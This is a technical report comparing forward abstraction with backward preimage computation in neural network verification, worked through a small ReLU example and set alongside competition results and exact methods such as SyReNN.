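# Working backward from output properties in neural network verification, compared with forward abstraction

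## What must a verifier prove, and what do forward and backward mean?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only a finite sample. Typical questions are whether an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel's value may change slightly, or whether a controller can ever issue a forbidden command. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, uses common file formats for networks (ONNX) and for the properties to prove (VNN-LIB). In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

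A verifier can start from the permitted inputs and compute the outputs they can produce, or start from the forbidden outputs and look for permitted inputs that could produce them. Both directions give the same verdict if the calculations are exact, but practical tools approximate, so the choice of direction can make a large difference.

### The network and the query

A feed-forward network sends its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to every entry. The last layer usually has no activation function. In a ReLU network, the activation function is max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and an activation pattern specifies which ReLU neurons are active.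 Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), gives the standard form of the query. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier must prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. X is the input region, often a box around one input, and the output property is that f(x) lies in Y. For a classifier, Y might contain every output in which the correct label scores higher than all the others. The outputs outside Y form the bad set, B. An input in X whose output falls in B is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the property.

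The image f(X) is the set of all outputs that the network produces from the input region X. The preimage f⁻¹(B) is the set of all inputs that the network maps into B, whether or not they lie in X.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and computes

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,
- a1 = max(0, z1) and a2 = max(0, z2),
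- y = a1 + a2.

The output property is y < 2.5, so the bad set is y ≥ 2.5. Checking the four activation patterns shows that the property holds. If both neurons are active, x2 cancels and y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, y equals x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most 2. If neither is active, y is 0. So the true maximum is 2, and the image is [0, 2], which lies 0.5 below the bad set.

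Checking every activation pattern does not scale, since n ReLU neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. A method that is fast on all networks is unlikely to exist, because the decision problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it remains NP-complete even for a very restricted class of networks with a fixed number of layers. Verifiers therefore trade off speed against the certainty of reaching an answer. A verifier is called sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict.

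Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if the property is true whenever the solver returns "holds", and they count false alarms as failures of completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound algorithm's counterexamples to be genuine, and it calls an algorithm complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time for any network. The second usage is easier to work with, because "unknown" is then a failure of completeness only. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a verification problem into subproblems by dividing the input region or by fixing a neuron as active or inactive. It computes a quick bound on each subproblem, and if the bound doesn't settle the subproblem, it splits that subproblem again.

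### Two exact checks, one verdict

The forward check asks whether the image meets the bad set, and the backward check asks whether the input region meets the preimage of the bad set. The two always agree:

f(X) ∩ B = ∅ exactly when X ∩ f⁻¹(B) = ∅.

f(X) and B intersect exactly when X and f⁻¹(B) do. If some output lies in both f(X) and B, then some x in X produced it, and that x belongs to f⁻¹(B). Conversely, any x in both X and f⁻¹(B) has an output in both f(X) and B. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, list the underlying identity, f(X) ∩ B = f(X ∩ f⁻¹(B)), among the basic facts about images and preimages. It holds for any function f, not only for neural networks.

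The same equivalence holds for ordinary programs. A Hoare triple {P} r {Q} means that every terminating run of program r from a state in P ends in Q. A necessary-condition triple (P) r (Q) means that every state from which r can reach Q lies in P. Ascari, Bruni and colleagues (2023) prove in *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* that (P) r (Q) holds exactly when {not P} r {not Q} does. If Q is the bad set and P is everything outside the input region, this is the equivalence for networks.

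In the running example, the backward check finds where y can reach 2.5. Each ReLU contributes the larger of zero and its input, so y is the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. It reaches 2.5 only where x1 ≥ 1.25 or x1 + |x2| ≥ 2.5. No point of the square satisfies either condition, since x1 is at most 1 there and x1 + |x2| is at most 2. The backward check therefore gives the same verdict as the image.

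Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, work through a somewhat larger network whose first layer also computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. They prove one property on the same square in three ways, which take very different amounts of work. The first, bound propagation, passes inequalities through the network once, from input to output. The second encodes the problem exactly as a mixed-integer program, with three yes-or-no variables and the negated property as a constraint, and finds that it has no solution. The third computes the exact preimage of the acceptable outputs, which consists of four polytopes (regions with flat sides) at the hidden layer and 16 at the input, and the 16 together cover the square.

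The choice of direction can change the approximation error, because a set that is easy to enclose tightly at the output may correspond to one that is hard to enclose at the input, or vice versa. Networks are not invertible, since many inputs can share an output. Albool and Shoukry (2026) point out in *BernBRS* that the set of inputs that lead to a target is therefore often non-convex and in separate pieces.

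The yes-or-no query is equally hard whether a verifier works forward or backward, because it is the same query, but fully describing the preimage is a larger task. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) cites a proof that computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists. This does not rule out working backward, because a method used only to reach a verdict can stop once it has shown that no bad input lies in the input region, without describing the rest of the preimage.

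The two directions also produce results that can be reused in different ways. Once the image of an input region is known, it can be used to check any output property on that region. For example, knowing that y fills [0, 2] on the square is enough to show that y < 2.5 and y < 3 hold and that y < 1.5 fails. A preimage is computed for one bad set, but can be compared with any input region. The two conditions above show, with no further analysis of the network, that y can reach 2.5 if x1 may go up to 1.3. The image is therefore more useful when the user expects to vary the requirement, and the preimage when the operating conditions may vary.

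### What an approximation can prove

An over-approximation of a set contains the whole set and may include other points, while an under-approximation lies entirely inside the set. Either kind can be sound, but each supports only one of the two verdicts.

| Approximate set | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation of the image | It misses the bad set | The property holds |
| Under-approximation of the image | It contains a bad output | The property fails |
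| Over-approximation of the preimage of the bad set | It misses the input region | The property holds |
| Under-approximation of the preimage of the bad set | It contains a point of the input region | The property fails |

When the condition in a row is not met, nothing follows about whether the property holds. Suppose a tool bounds a1 and a2 separately in the running example. Each can reach 2, so the tool encloses the image in [0, 4]. This interval overlaps the bad set only because it includes outputs above 2, which the network never produces. An enclosure of [0, 2.4] would also overestimate the maximum, but it would still prove the property. The same is true of any overestimate smaller than 0.5.

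Backward over-approximation can also be somewhat loose and still prove the property. If a tool cannot find the exact preimage of y ≥ 2.5 and returns the larger set where y ≥ 2.2, that set still does not intersect the square, so the proof succeeds. If the tool returns the set where y ≥ 1.9, the set includes the edge x1 = 1, and the result is "unknown".

The property in the example is true, so to illustrate refutation we replace it with y < 1.5. Since y is never less than 2·x1, every point of the square with x1 ≥ 0.75 violates the new property. That strip is an under-approximation of the preimage (it leaves out the bad input x1 = 0.7, x2 = 1, for instance), but any point in it refutes the property. The simplest forward counterpart is running the network on a single input, which yields one certain member of the image. Ascari and colleagues make a distinction that also applies to networks. A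 forward under-approximation shows that an error is reachable, but not necessarily where it comes from, whereas a backward one gives starting points that lead to it.

Some tools approximate the preimage of the acceptable outputs instead of the bad ones. The logic is the same, since an input that does not map into the bad set maps into the acceptable set. An under-approximation of the acceptable preimage proves the property if it covers the whole input region. Its complement is then an over-approximation of the bad preimage that is disjoint from the region.

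One practical difficulty affects only the backward rows. Forets and Schilling observe that for ReLU networks the preimage of even a single output is in general a union of unbounded pieces. In the example, the inputs x1 = −10, x2 = 20 and x1 = −10, x2 = −20 both give the bad output y = 10. Every point of the plane lies midway between two bad inputs, one far above it and one far below, so the only convex set that contains the whole preimage is the entire plane, which is useless as an over-approximation. A verifier can avoid this problem by looking for bad inputs only within the input region. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the intersection of the preimage with the input region as the restricted preimage, which is empty in the example.

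### Three meanings of "backward"

The literature uses "backward" for three calculations that run from the last layer to the first. Only one of them is the backward analysis that this report compares with forward abstraction.

Gradient backpropagation, used in training, computes how fast the output changes as each earlier quantity changes. At the input (0.5, 0.2), both neurons in the example are active, and the gradient of y is 2 with respect to x1 and 0 with respect to x2. This gradient describes the network only at and immediately around that point, so it proves nothing about the rest of the square. Verifiers use gradients for search. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) tighten their bounds by gradient ascent over adjustable parameters, and a separate theorem guarantees that each bound is sound for every permitted parameter value.

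Back-substitution computes a linear bound on a neuron by rewriting it layer by layer in terms of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues call this "backward-mode" linear relaxation. The name fits the order of the rewriting but is misleading about the direction of the analysis, because back-substitution is a step of forward abstraction that still aims to find how large y can get over the input region. A simple test of direction is whether changing the threshold from 2.5 to 3 changes the computed bounds. Under plain back-substitution it does not, because the threshold is used only in the final comparison.

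Backward analysis of an output constraint depends on the threshold. It assumes that the output is bad and works out what must have been true earlier in the network. In the example, y ≥ 2.5 together with a2 ≤ 2 forces a1 ≥ 0.5. Every bad input in the square must satisfy this constraint, though other inputs need not (at x1 = x2 = 0, a1 is 0). With a threshold of 3, the same step gives a1 ≥ 1. If such constraints contradict each other, no bad input exists. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022), on verifying graph neural networks that allocate computing jobs, uses this rule. Its backward pass starts from the negated output property, and if the set of possible values at some layer becomes empty, the verifier can soundly report that the property holds.

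One tool can work backward in more than one way. Albool and Shoukry's tool verifies networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLUs. It uses back-substitution within a step they call forward bounding, and alternates that step with backward contraction, which starts from the target outputs and narrows the possible values of earlier neurons.

Surveys also do not always divide forward from backward methods in the same way. Kwiatkowska and Zhang classify methods by whether they start from the input or the output space, but list SyReNN under backward analysis because its result is a partition of the input space. SyReNN builds that partition from the first layer onward and needs no output constraint, so it is a forward method by the threshold test.

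## How does forward abstraction work, and where does it lose precision?

Forward abstraction replaces the true set of values at each layer with a simpler shape that contains it. The verifier starts with a shape that covers the input region and applies one rule per layer. Each rule takes a shape containing every possible output of the previous layer and returns one containing every possible output of the next. The last shape therefore over-approximates the image of the input region. The method comes from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis in which a family of such shapes is called an "abstract domain". *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) traces its use on neural networks to *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018).

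The main difficulty is the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output is always z, so the abstraction of the ReLU is exact in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The graph of its output then bends at zero, and the verifier has to enclose the graph in a region with straight sides. Domains differ in what they store for each neuron and in how they draw that region.

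### Intervals

Interval propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower bound. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the running example, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so a1 and a2 lie in [0, 2], which gives the loose enclosure [0, 4] for y mentioned earlier. The ReLU step loses no precision here, since [0, 2] is the exact range of each neuron, so all of the error comes from the final addition. For y to reach 4, a1 and a2 would both have to be 2, but the intervals don't capture the fact that a1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and a2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

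Such errors can compound quickly, even without ReLUs. The example's first layer maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Applying this map twice gives (2·x1, 2·x2), so each entry stays within [−2, 2], but intervals give [−4, 4]. The factor by which intervals overestimate the range doubles with every two further layers.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope tracks shared dependencies by representing each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns that each range over [−1, 1]. Two neurons that depend on the same input share its symbol, so weighted sums are exact. In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, which gives z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. Adding z1 and z2 gives 2·e1, with the correct range [−2, 2].

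An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. The usual one places the graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), and a new noise symbol covers the gap between them. With l = −2 and u = 2, the lines are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so

- a1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2,
- a2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + e4/2,
- y = a1 + a2 = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2.

The range of y is [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than the interval result of 4, but the lower bound is worse, because the line z/2 falls below zero where the ReLU does not. Both results are sound, so a tool can intersect them to get [0, 3].

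Precision depends as much on the ReLU rule as on the choice of domain. In a worked illustration, Li and colleagues use a coarser rule that replaces an unstable neuron with an independent value between 0 and u. On the running example, this gives a1 = 1 + e3 and a2 = 1 + e4, so y is again in [0, 4]. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a zonotope verifier with rules designed for neural networks. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, DeepZ verified 97% of the cases tested, in 133 seconds on average.

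### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The third approach gives every neuron a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons, and two numerical bounds. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as DeepPoly. CROWN is a closely related method. The running example is the first part of the DeepPoly paper's example network.

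For a weighted sum, the linear bounds are simply the sum itself. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle with three sides:

- a ≥ 0,
- a ≥ z,
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

DeepPoly keeps the upper side but only one of the two lower sides, whichever leaves the smaller area. With l = −2 and u = 2, the two areas are equal, and DeepPoly uses 0 ≤ a ≤ z/2 + 1.

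Keeping both lower bounds for each unstable neuron would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. A sum containing p unstable neurons with positive weights would have 2ᵖ lower bounds. In the example, these would be 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. Their maximum equals y, so keeping all four would describe y exactly from below, but DeepPoly keeps only y ≥ 0.

Back-substitution turns these linear bounds into numbers, starting at the neuron in question:

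- y = a1 + a2
- y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1)
- y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2
- y ≤ 3, because x1 is at most 1.

The x2 terms cancel in the third line, which is impossible with intervals. Substituting a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2 in the first line would give 4 again. An upper bound uses the upper line for neurons with positive coefficients and the lower line for neurons with negative ones. For example, a1 − a2 is at most (z1/2 + 1) − 0.

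The last step needs no optimisation software when the input region is a box. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the maximum and minimum of a linear expression A·x + c on a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε. The maximum is A·x̂ + |A|·ε + c, and the minimum is A·x̂ − |A|·ε + c. Here A = (1, 0), c = 2, x̂ = (0, 0) and ε = (1, 1), so the maximum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

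The lower line of an unstable neuron can be λz for any λ between 0 and 1, since all these lines lie below the ReLU. α-CROWN, an optimised version of CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. This does not help in the example, because the upper bound on y uses only the upper lines. A linear program that kept all three sides of both triangles would do no better, because it allows x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a1 = a2 = 1.5, which again gives y = 3, although the network's actual output there is 2.

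So intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds all fail to prove y < 2.5.

### Using the property without assuming a bad output

Back-substitution can start from the output property instead of a single output neuron. For a classifier, the useful quantity is the difference between the correct label's score and another label's score. In the full network in the DeepPoly paper, bounding the two outputs separately puts the first in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2], which allows a difference as low as −1. The verifier instead adds a neuron that computes the difference and back-substitutes from there. A term common to both outputs then cancels, and the difference lies in [1, 4]. The proof succeeds because this range is entirely positive.

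This folds the property's coefficients into the last layer, but it is still forward abstraction by the threshold test. In the running example, the extra neuron would compute y − 2.5, and back-substitution would give the upper bound x1 − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. This is inconclusive because a proof needs a negative upper bound. A different threshold would change only the constant in the bound. The calculation never assumes y ≥ 2.5, so its result, y ≤ x1 + 2, holds for every input in the square and bounds the image in the only direction the property needs.

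### Where the error comes from

The linear bound is 1 too high because of the gap between the upper line z/2 + 1 and the ReLU. The two meet at z = −2 and z = 2 and are furthest apart at z = 0, where the line gives 1 and the ReLU gives 0. At every corner of the square, one of z1 and z2 is 0 and the other is at an end of its range. At (1, 1), for instance, z1 = 2 and z2 = 0. The bound on y is therefore 1 too high at all four corners, including the two where y reaches its maximum.

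This error has two causes. The first is the relaxation of the unstable neurons, which wouldn't be needed if they were stable. The second is a lost dependency, though a subtler one than with intervals. Linear bounds relate a1 and a2 to the inputs, but they relax each neuron separately. The best linear upper bound on y over the square is x1 + 1, and finding it requires considering both neurons together.

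Experiments on larger networks show how often such errors prevent a proof. Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with DeepZ on a digit classifier with 1,810 hidden neurons, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.01. DeepPoly proved 69% of the robustness properties and DeepZ proved 46%. Both tools are sound, so for at least 23% of the images the property was true and DeepZ failed only because it was imprecise. But DeepZ proved slightly more on a convolutional network trained to be easy to verify, with pixel changes of up to 0.2. It proved 79% in an average of 7 seconds, while DeepPoly proved 78% in an average of 61 seconds. With changes of up to 0.3, DeepPoly proved 43% and DeepZ proved 37%.

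Forward abstraction loses more precision in deeper networks because each layer's relaxation depends on the bounds from earlier layers. Looser bounds mean more unstable neurons and larger triangles, which loosen the next layer's bounds. Suppose the example's output y were the input to another ReLU. Its true range is [0, 2], so that neuron is stable, but the zonotope's range of [−1, 3] makes it look unstable and forces another approximation. *Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* warns that the imprecision can grow exponentially with depth. Its graph neural networks unroll to over 100 layers, whereas the verifiers available at the time mostly targeted networks with fewer than 20.

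Other operations need their own relaxations. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, multiply pairs of variables, and the graph of a product is a curved surface. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) starts with two planes, p and q, that both lie above this surface. Taking the lower plane at each point gives a tighter bound than either plane alone, but this bound is no longer linear. Since min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q), it can be written with a ReLU and handled with existing ReLU relaxations. In tests on 10 models and 1,400 verification tasks, this improved precision in most cases but made verification somewhat slower.

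The last source of error, specific to the forward direction, is that the bounds must hold for all inputs in the region, including those that could never produce a bad output. In the example, every input with x1 ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1, so half of the square is irrelevant to whether y can reach 2.5. The upper lines must still be valid there, which raises them everywhere else. Repeating the calculation on only the half with x1 ≥ 0 narrows the range of z1 and z2 to [−1, 2] and lowers the bound on y from 3 to 8/3. Backward refinement uses the output constraint to rule out such irrelevant values.

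Forward abstraction can regain precision by dividing the input region into smaller parts. The DeepPoly paper gives the example of an image of a 3 that may be rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees, after a small change to each pixel. The verifier failed when it treated all the rotated images as one region. It also failed when it divided the angles into 220 ranges but enclosed the images in each range only loosely. It succeeded when it also split each range into 300 parts to compute a tighter enclosure. This proof took about eight minutes, compared with a few seconds for the single-region attempt.

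### Speed and reuse

Forward abstraction takes a predictable amount of computation because it processes the layers once and does not search. Interval propagation needs roughly as much arithmetic as two ordinary evaluations of the network. Back-substitution needs more. With L layers of at most n neurons, Singh and colleagues report that bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²·L operations, which comes to n³·L² if every neuron needs its own back-substitution. The neurons within a layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process them in parallel.

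The intermediate bounds, like the image, can be reused for every output property on the same input region. Verifying a ten-label classifier around one input requires bounding nine score differences, and all nine back-substitutions can use the same hidden-layer bounds.

Zhou and colleagues report that existing branch-and-bound implementations usually compute the intermediate bounds once, at the start, and then tighten only the final layer's bounds for each subproblem, because recomputing all the bounds is slow. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while keeping the old linear bounds and only evaluating them on a smaller input box takes 0.3 seconds. However, any looseness in the fixed intermediate bounds carries over into every subproblem, which leads to more splitting.

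### What current verifiers use

Linear bounds and zonotopes remain the core of the leading tools. The table gives the 2025 placings from Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 placings from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Star sets, which appear in two rows, extend zonotopes by allowing linear constraints on the noise symbols.

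| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Main forward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Linear bounds |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Zonotopes |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Network abstraction inside a SAT-style solver |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | Star sets |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | Zonotopes |

All of these tools combine forward abstraction with something else, such as splitting, exact solvers or a search for counterexamples. The 2026 competition also included a baseline, SuperSimple, whose results show roughly what linear bounds achieve alone. It first uses gradient search to look for a counterexample, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of these steps settles the property. In the regular track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, of which SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN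 found 1,182. The comparison somewhat overstates the weakness of plain linear bounds, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and took part in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN.

Much of what α,β-CROWN adds is branch and bound, which can take a long time when the initial bounds are loose. Ladner and colleagues describe a test on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, in which α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

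## What does it take to compute the inputs behind an output exactly?

None of the forward abstractions tried on the running example proved y < 2.5. An exact backward calculation does prove it, using only substitution and case distinctions. It starts from the bad set and finds, one layer at a time, all the values that lead to it. Each step is easy, but the number of cases can grow very fast.

### Affine layers

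Verifiers usually describe the bad set as a polyhedron, which is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Each inequality defines a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. With a matrix H and a vector d, a polyhedron of outputs is the set of all y with

Hy + d ≤ 0,

where each row is one inequality. Suppose an affine layer (weights and biases, without the activation function) computes y = Wx + b. An input leads into the set exactly when its output satisfies the inequalities, so the preimage is

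H(Wx + b) + d ≤ 0, or equivalently (HW)x + (Hb + d) ≤ 0.

The preimage is another polyhedron with the same number of inequalities, and finding it takes only matrix multiplication and addition. Forets and Schilling note that some of the new inequalities may be redundant, and that the preimage is empty if the inequalities contradict one another.

The rule never inverts W, so W can have any shape. The last layer in the running example has W = (1, 1) and b = 0. This W has no inverse, because y alone does not determine a1 and a2. The bad set y ≥ 2.5 can be written as −y + 2.5 ≤ 0, so H = −1 and d = 2.5. Substitution then gives a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. This half-plane still includes points that no ReLU layer can output, such as a1 = −10, a2 = 20, and the next step removes them.

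### ReLU layers

A ReLU layer is not affine, but it becomes affine once the activation pattern is fixed. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Under that pattern the layer computes a = Dz, so the affine rule applies. The part of the preimage of Ha + d ≤ 0 that belongs to this pattern is the polyhedron defined by

- HDz + d ≤ 0,
- zᵢ ≥ 0 for every active neuron i,
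- zᵢ ≤ 0 for every inactive neuron i.

The whole preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all patterns. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, and some of their polyhedra may be empty.

To continue through earlier layers, a tool applies the two rules to each piece separately, since the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages. For k layers of n ReLU neurons, Forets and Schilling give an upper limit on the order of 2ᵏⁿ pieces. Kwiatkowska and Zhang found 16 pieces for a small network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, which reaches this limit.

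The method predates its use in verification, and Forets and Schilling trace it to a 1999 paper by Maire on extracting rules from networks. The earlier work relied on assumptions that ReLU does not meet, such as a bounded range of activation values, so Forets and Schilling extend the method to ReLU. The method also requires a piecewise affine activation function. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, point out that no finite set of affine pieces reproduces a function such as x², which curves everywhere. The same applies to networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

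### The running example over all real inputs

The half-plane a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5 splits into four cases. Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 turns each condition on z1 and z2 into a condition on the inputs.

| Active neurons | Condition on z1 and z2 | Condition on x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0, z1 + z2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≥ 1.25, −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 |
| Only a1 | z1 ≥ 2.5, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5, x2 ≥ x1 |
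| Only a2 | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 − x2 ≥ 2.5, x2 ≤ −x1 |
| Neither | 0 ≥ 2.5 | No inputs |

The earlier check showed that no point of the square satisfies any of these conditions, so the property holds. A tool would check this by adding the square's inequalities to those of each piece and using a linear-programming solver to determine whether any point satisfies them all.

All three non-empty pieces are unbounded. When only a1 is active, for example, x2 can grow without limit. Inactive neurons are a general source of unboundedness because D removes an inactive neuron's z from the output constraint, leaving only the condition z ≤ 0, which allows any negative number.

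An exact preimage over all real inputs can prove properties that hold for every input, although its unbounded pieces make approximation harder. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to imitate x²/20 on inputs from −20 to 20. The preimage of y ≤ 0 was empty, which proves that the network's output is positive for every real input. They also computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105, far outside the training range, and found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The true function reaches those values at roughly ±45. A forward method could have found these intervals only by searching a wide range of inputs, because the training data doesn't indicate where they are.

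### Weakest preconditions

In program verification, the weakest precondition of a program for a condition Q is the set of all starting states from which the program ends in a state satisfying Q. "Weakest" means least restrictive. Sotoudeh and Thakur apply the term to networks, calling a set of inputs a precondition for an output set if every input in it maps into that output set. The empty set qualifies, and the weakest precondition is the largest such set within the inputs of interest. The weakest precondition for the bad set is the restricted preimage defined earlier.

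The calculation is also the same as in program verification. To take a condition backward through an assignment such as y := a1 + a2, a program verifier replaces y with a1 + a2 in the condition. This is the affine rule. To take a condition backward through an if statement, the verifier handles each branch separately, adds the condition for taking that branch, and takes the union of the results. A ReLU neuron is the if statement "if z > 0 then a := z, else a := 0", so this gives the ReLU rule. Each activation pattern therefore corresponds to one path through a program. Unlike most programs, networks of this kind have no loops, so the backward calculation always finishes.

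### Why the representation matters

Half-spaces are easy to carry backward through a layer by substitution, but they can be awkward to carry forward. Vincent and Schwager (2022) explain in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* that if a layer's matrix has an inverse, a tool can write the old variables in terms of the new ones and substitute as before. Otherwise, some of the old variables remain, and the tool must eliminate them. In a ReLU network, the matrix usually has no inverse, because a single inactive neuron puts a row of zeros in D.

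The running example needs such an elimination even when both neurons are active. In that part of the square, y = 2·x1, x1 ≤ 1, −x1 ≤ x2 ≤ x1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1. Replacing x1 with y/2 gives y ≤ 2 and −y/2 ≤ x2 ≤ y/2. Fourier–Motzkin elimination then removes x2 by requiring every lower bound on it to be no greater than every upper bound. The lower bounds −y/2 and −1 and the upper bounds y/2 and 1 give four inequalities, which reduce to y ≥ 0. Together with y ≤ 2, this makes the image of this part [0, 2]. With m/2 lower bounds and m/2 upper bounds, eliminating one variable can produce m²/4 inequalities, and a wide layer may require many eliminations.

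The alternative is to describe a bounded polyhedron by its corners. The tool can then push it forward simply by applying the layer to each corner and taking the smallest convex set around the results. But a box with n dimensions has 2n sides and 2ⁿ corners, so with 20 inputs a tool would store about a million corners instead of 40 inequalities. Corners alone also cannot describe an unbounded preimage. *NNV* (2020), which presents an early version of the NNV verifier, attributes the poor scaling of exact forward propagation to computationally intensive affine maps and repeated conversion between half-spaces and corners.

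Half-spaces, however, are more sensitive to rounding errors than corners are. Sotoudeh and Thakur observe that a small error in the slope of a boundary grows without limit along that boundary, and that such errors can compound over many layers. A rounding error in a corner only moves that corner slightly. So the method is exact, but an implementation that uses ordinary floating-point numbers may not be.

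Working backward with half-spaces takes less computation per piece, but it does not reduce the number of pieces, because exact forward propagation splits in the same way. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) builds the forward image of a ReLU layer with n neurons from one case with every neuron active, one with every neuron inactive and 2ⁿ − 2 mixed cases.

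A backward calculation that ignores the input region has to consider patterns that no permitted input produces, or that no input produces at all. In networks with many neurons per layer, where Forets and Schilling could not list all the pieces, they found that most of the ones they tried were empty. A calculation that starts from the input region only has to consider patterns that occur there. If the example's region were 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4, both neurons would always be active, and one case would settle the property, since 2·x1 cannot reach 2.5.

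### How far exact methods have got

The exact methods that have handled realistic networks use this advantage. They first divide the input space into regions where the activation pattern is constant, then apply the backward substitution once in each region.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, implemented in the tool SyReNN, starts with one polygon of inputs. At each ReLU layer, it checks whether any neuron's input changes sign between the polygon's corners. If so, it cuts the polygon along the line where that input is zero, and repeats this until no neuron's input changes sign inside any polygon. The result is a list of polygons, each paired with the affine function that the network computes there. On each polygon, that function determines which inputs lead to a given output set.

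Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that has become a standard benchmark. The network takes five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a strong right turn. They fixed the intruder's heading and both speeds, so only the intruder's position could vary, and computed the exact set of positions that lead to each piece of advice. Over eight such scenarios, the method produced between 30,769 and 38,965 polygons and took 10.2 to 13.0 seconds on 16 processor cores.

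Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the exact method with deriving preconditions from DeepPoly's linear bounds. To tighten those bounds, they cut each slice into a grid and analysed each cell separately. A grid of 25 by 25 cells took 8 to 10 seconds. One of 100 by 100 cells took 128 to 153 seconds, more than 11 times as long as the exact method, and was still noticeably imprecise. DeepPoly was built for yes-or-no questions about small regions with many inputs, and they acknowledge that this comparison uses it for something it was not designed to do.

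The main restriction is that the polygons must be two-dimensional, because cutting a polygon is easy when its corners form a simple loop, and in higher dimensions they don't. A result for one slice holds only for the fixed values of the other three inputs, and no finite number of slices covers a five-dimensional region. Even in two dimensions, the number of polygons grows exponentially in the worst case.

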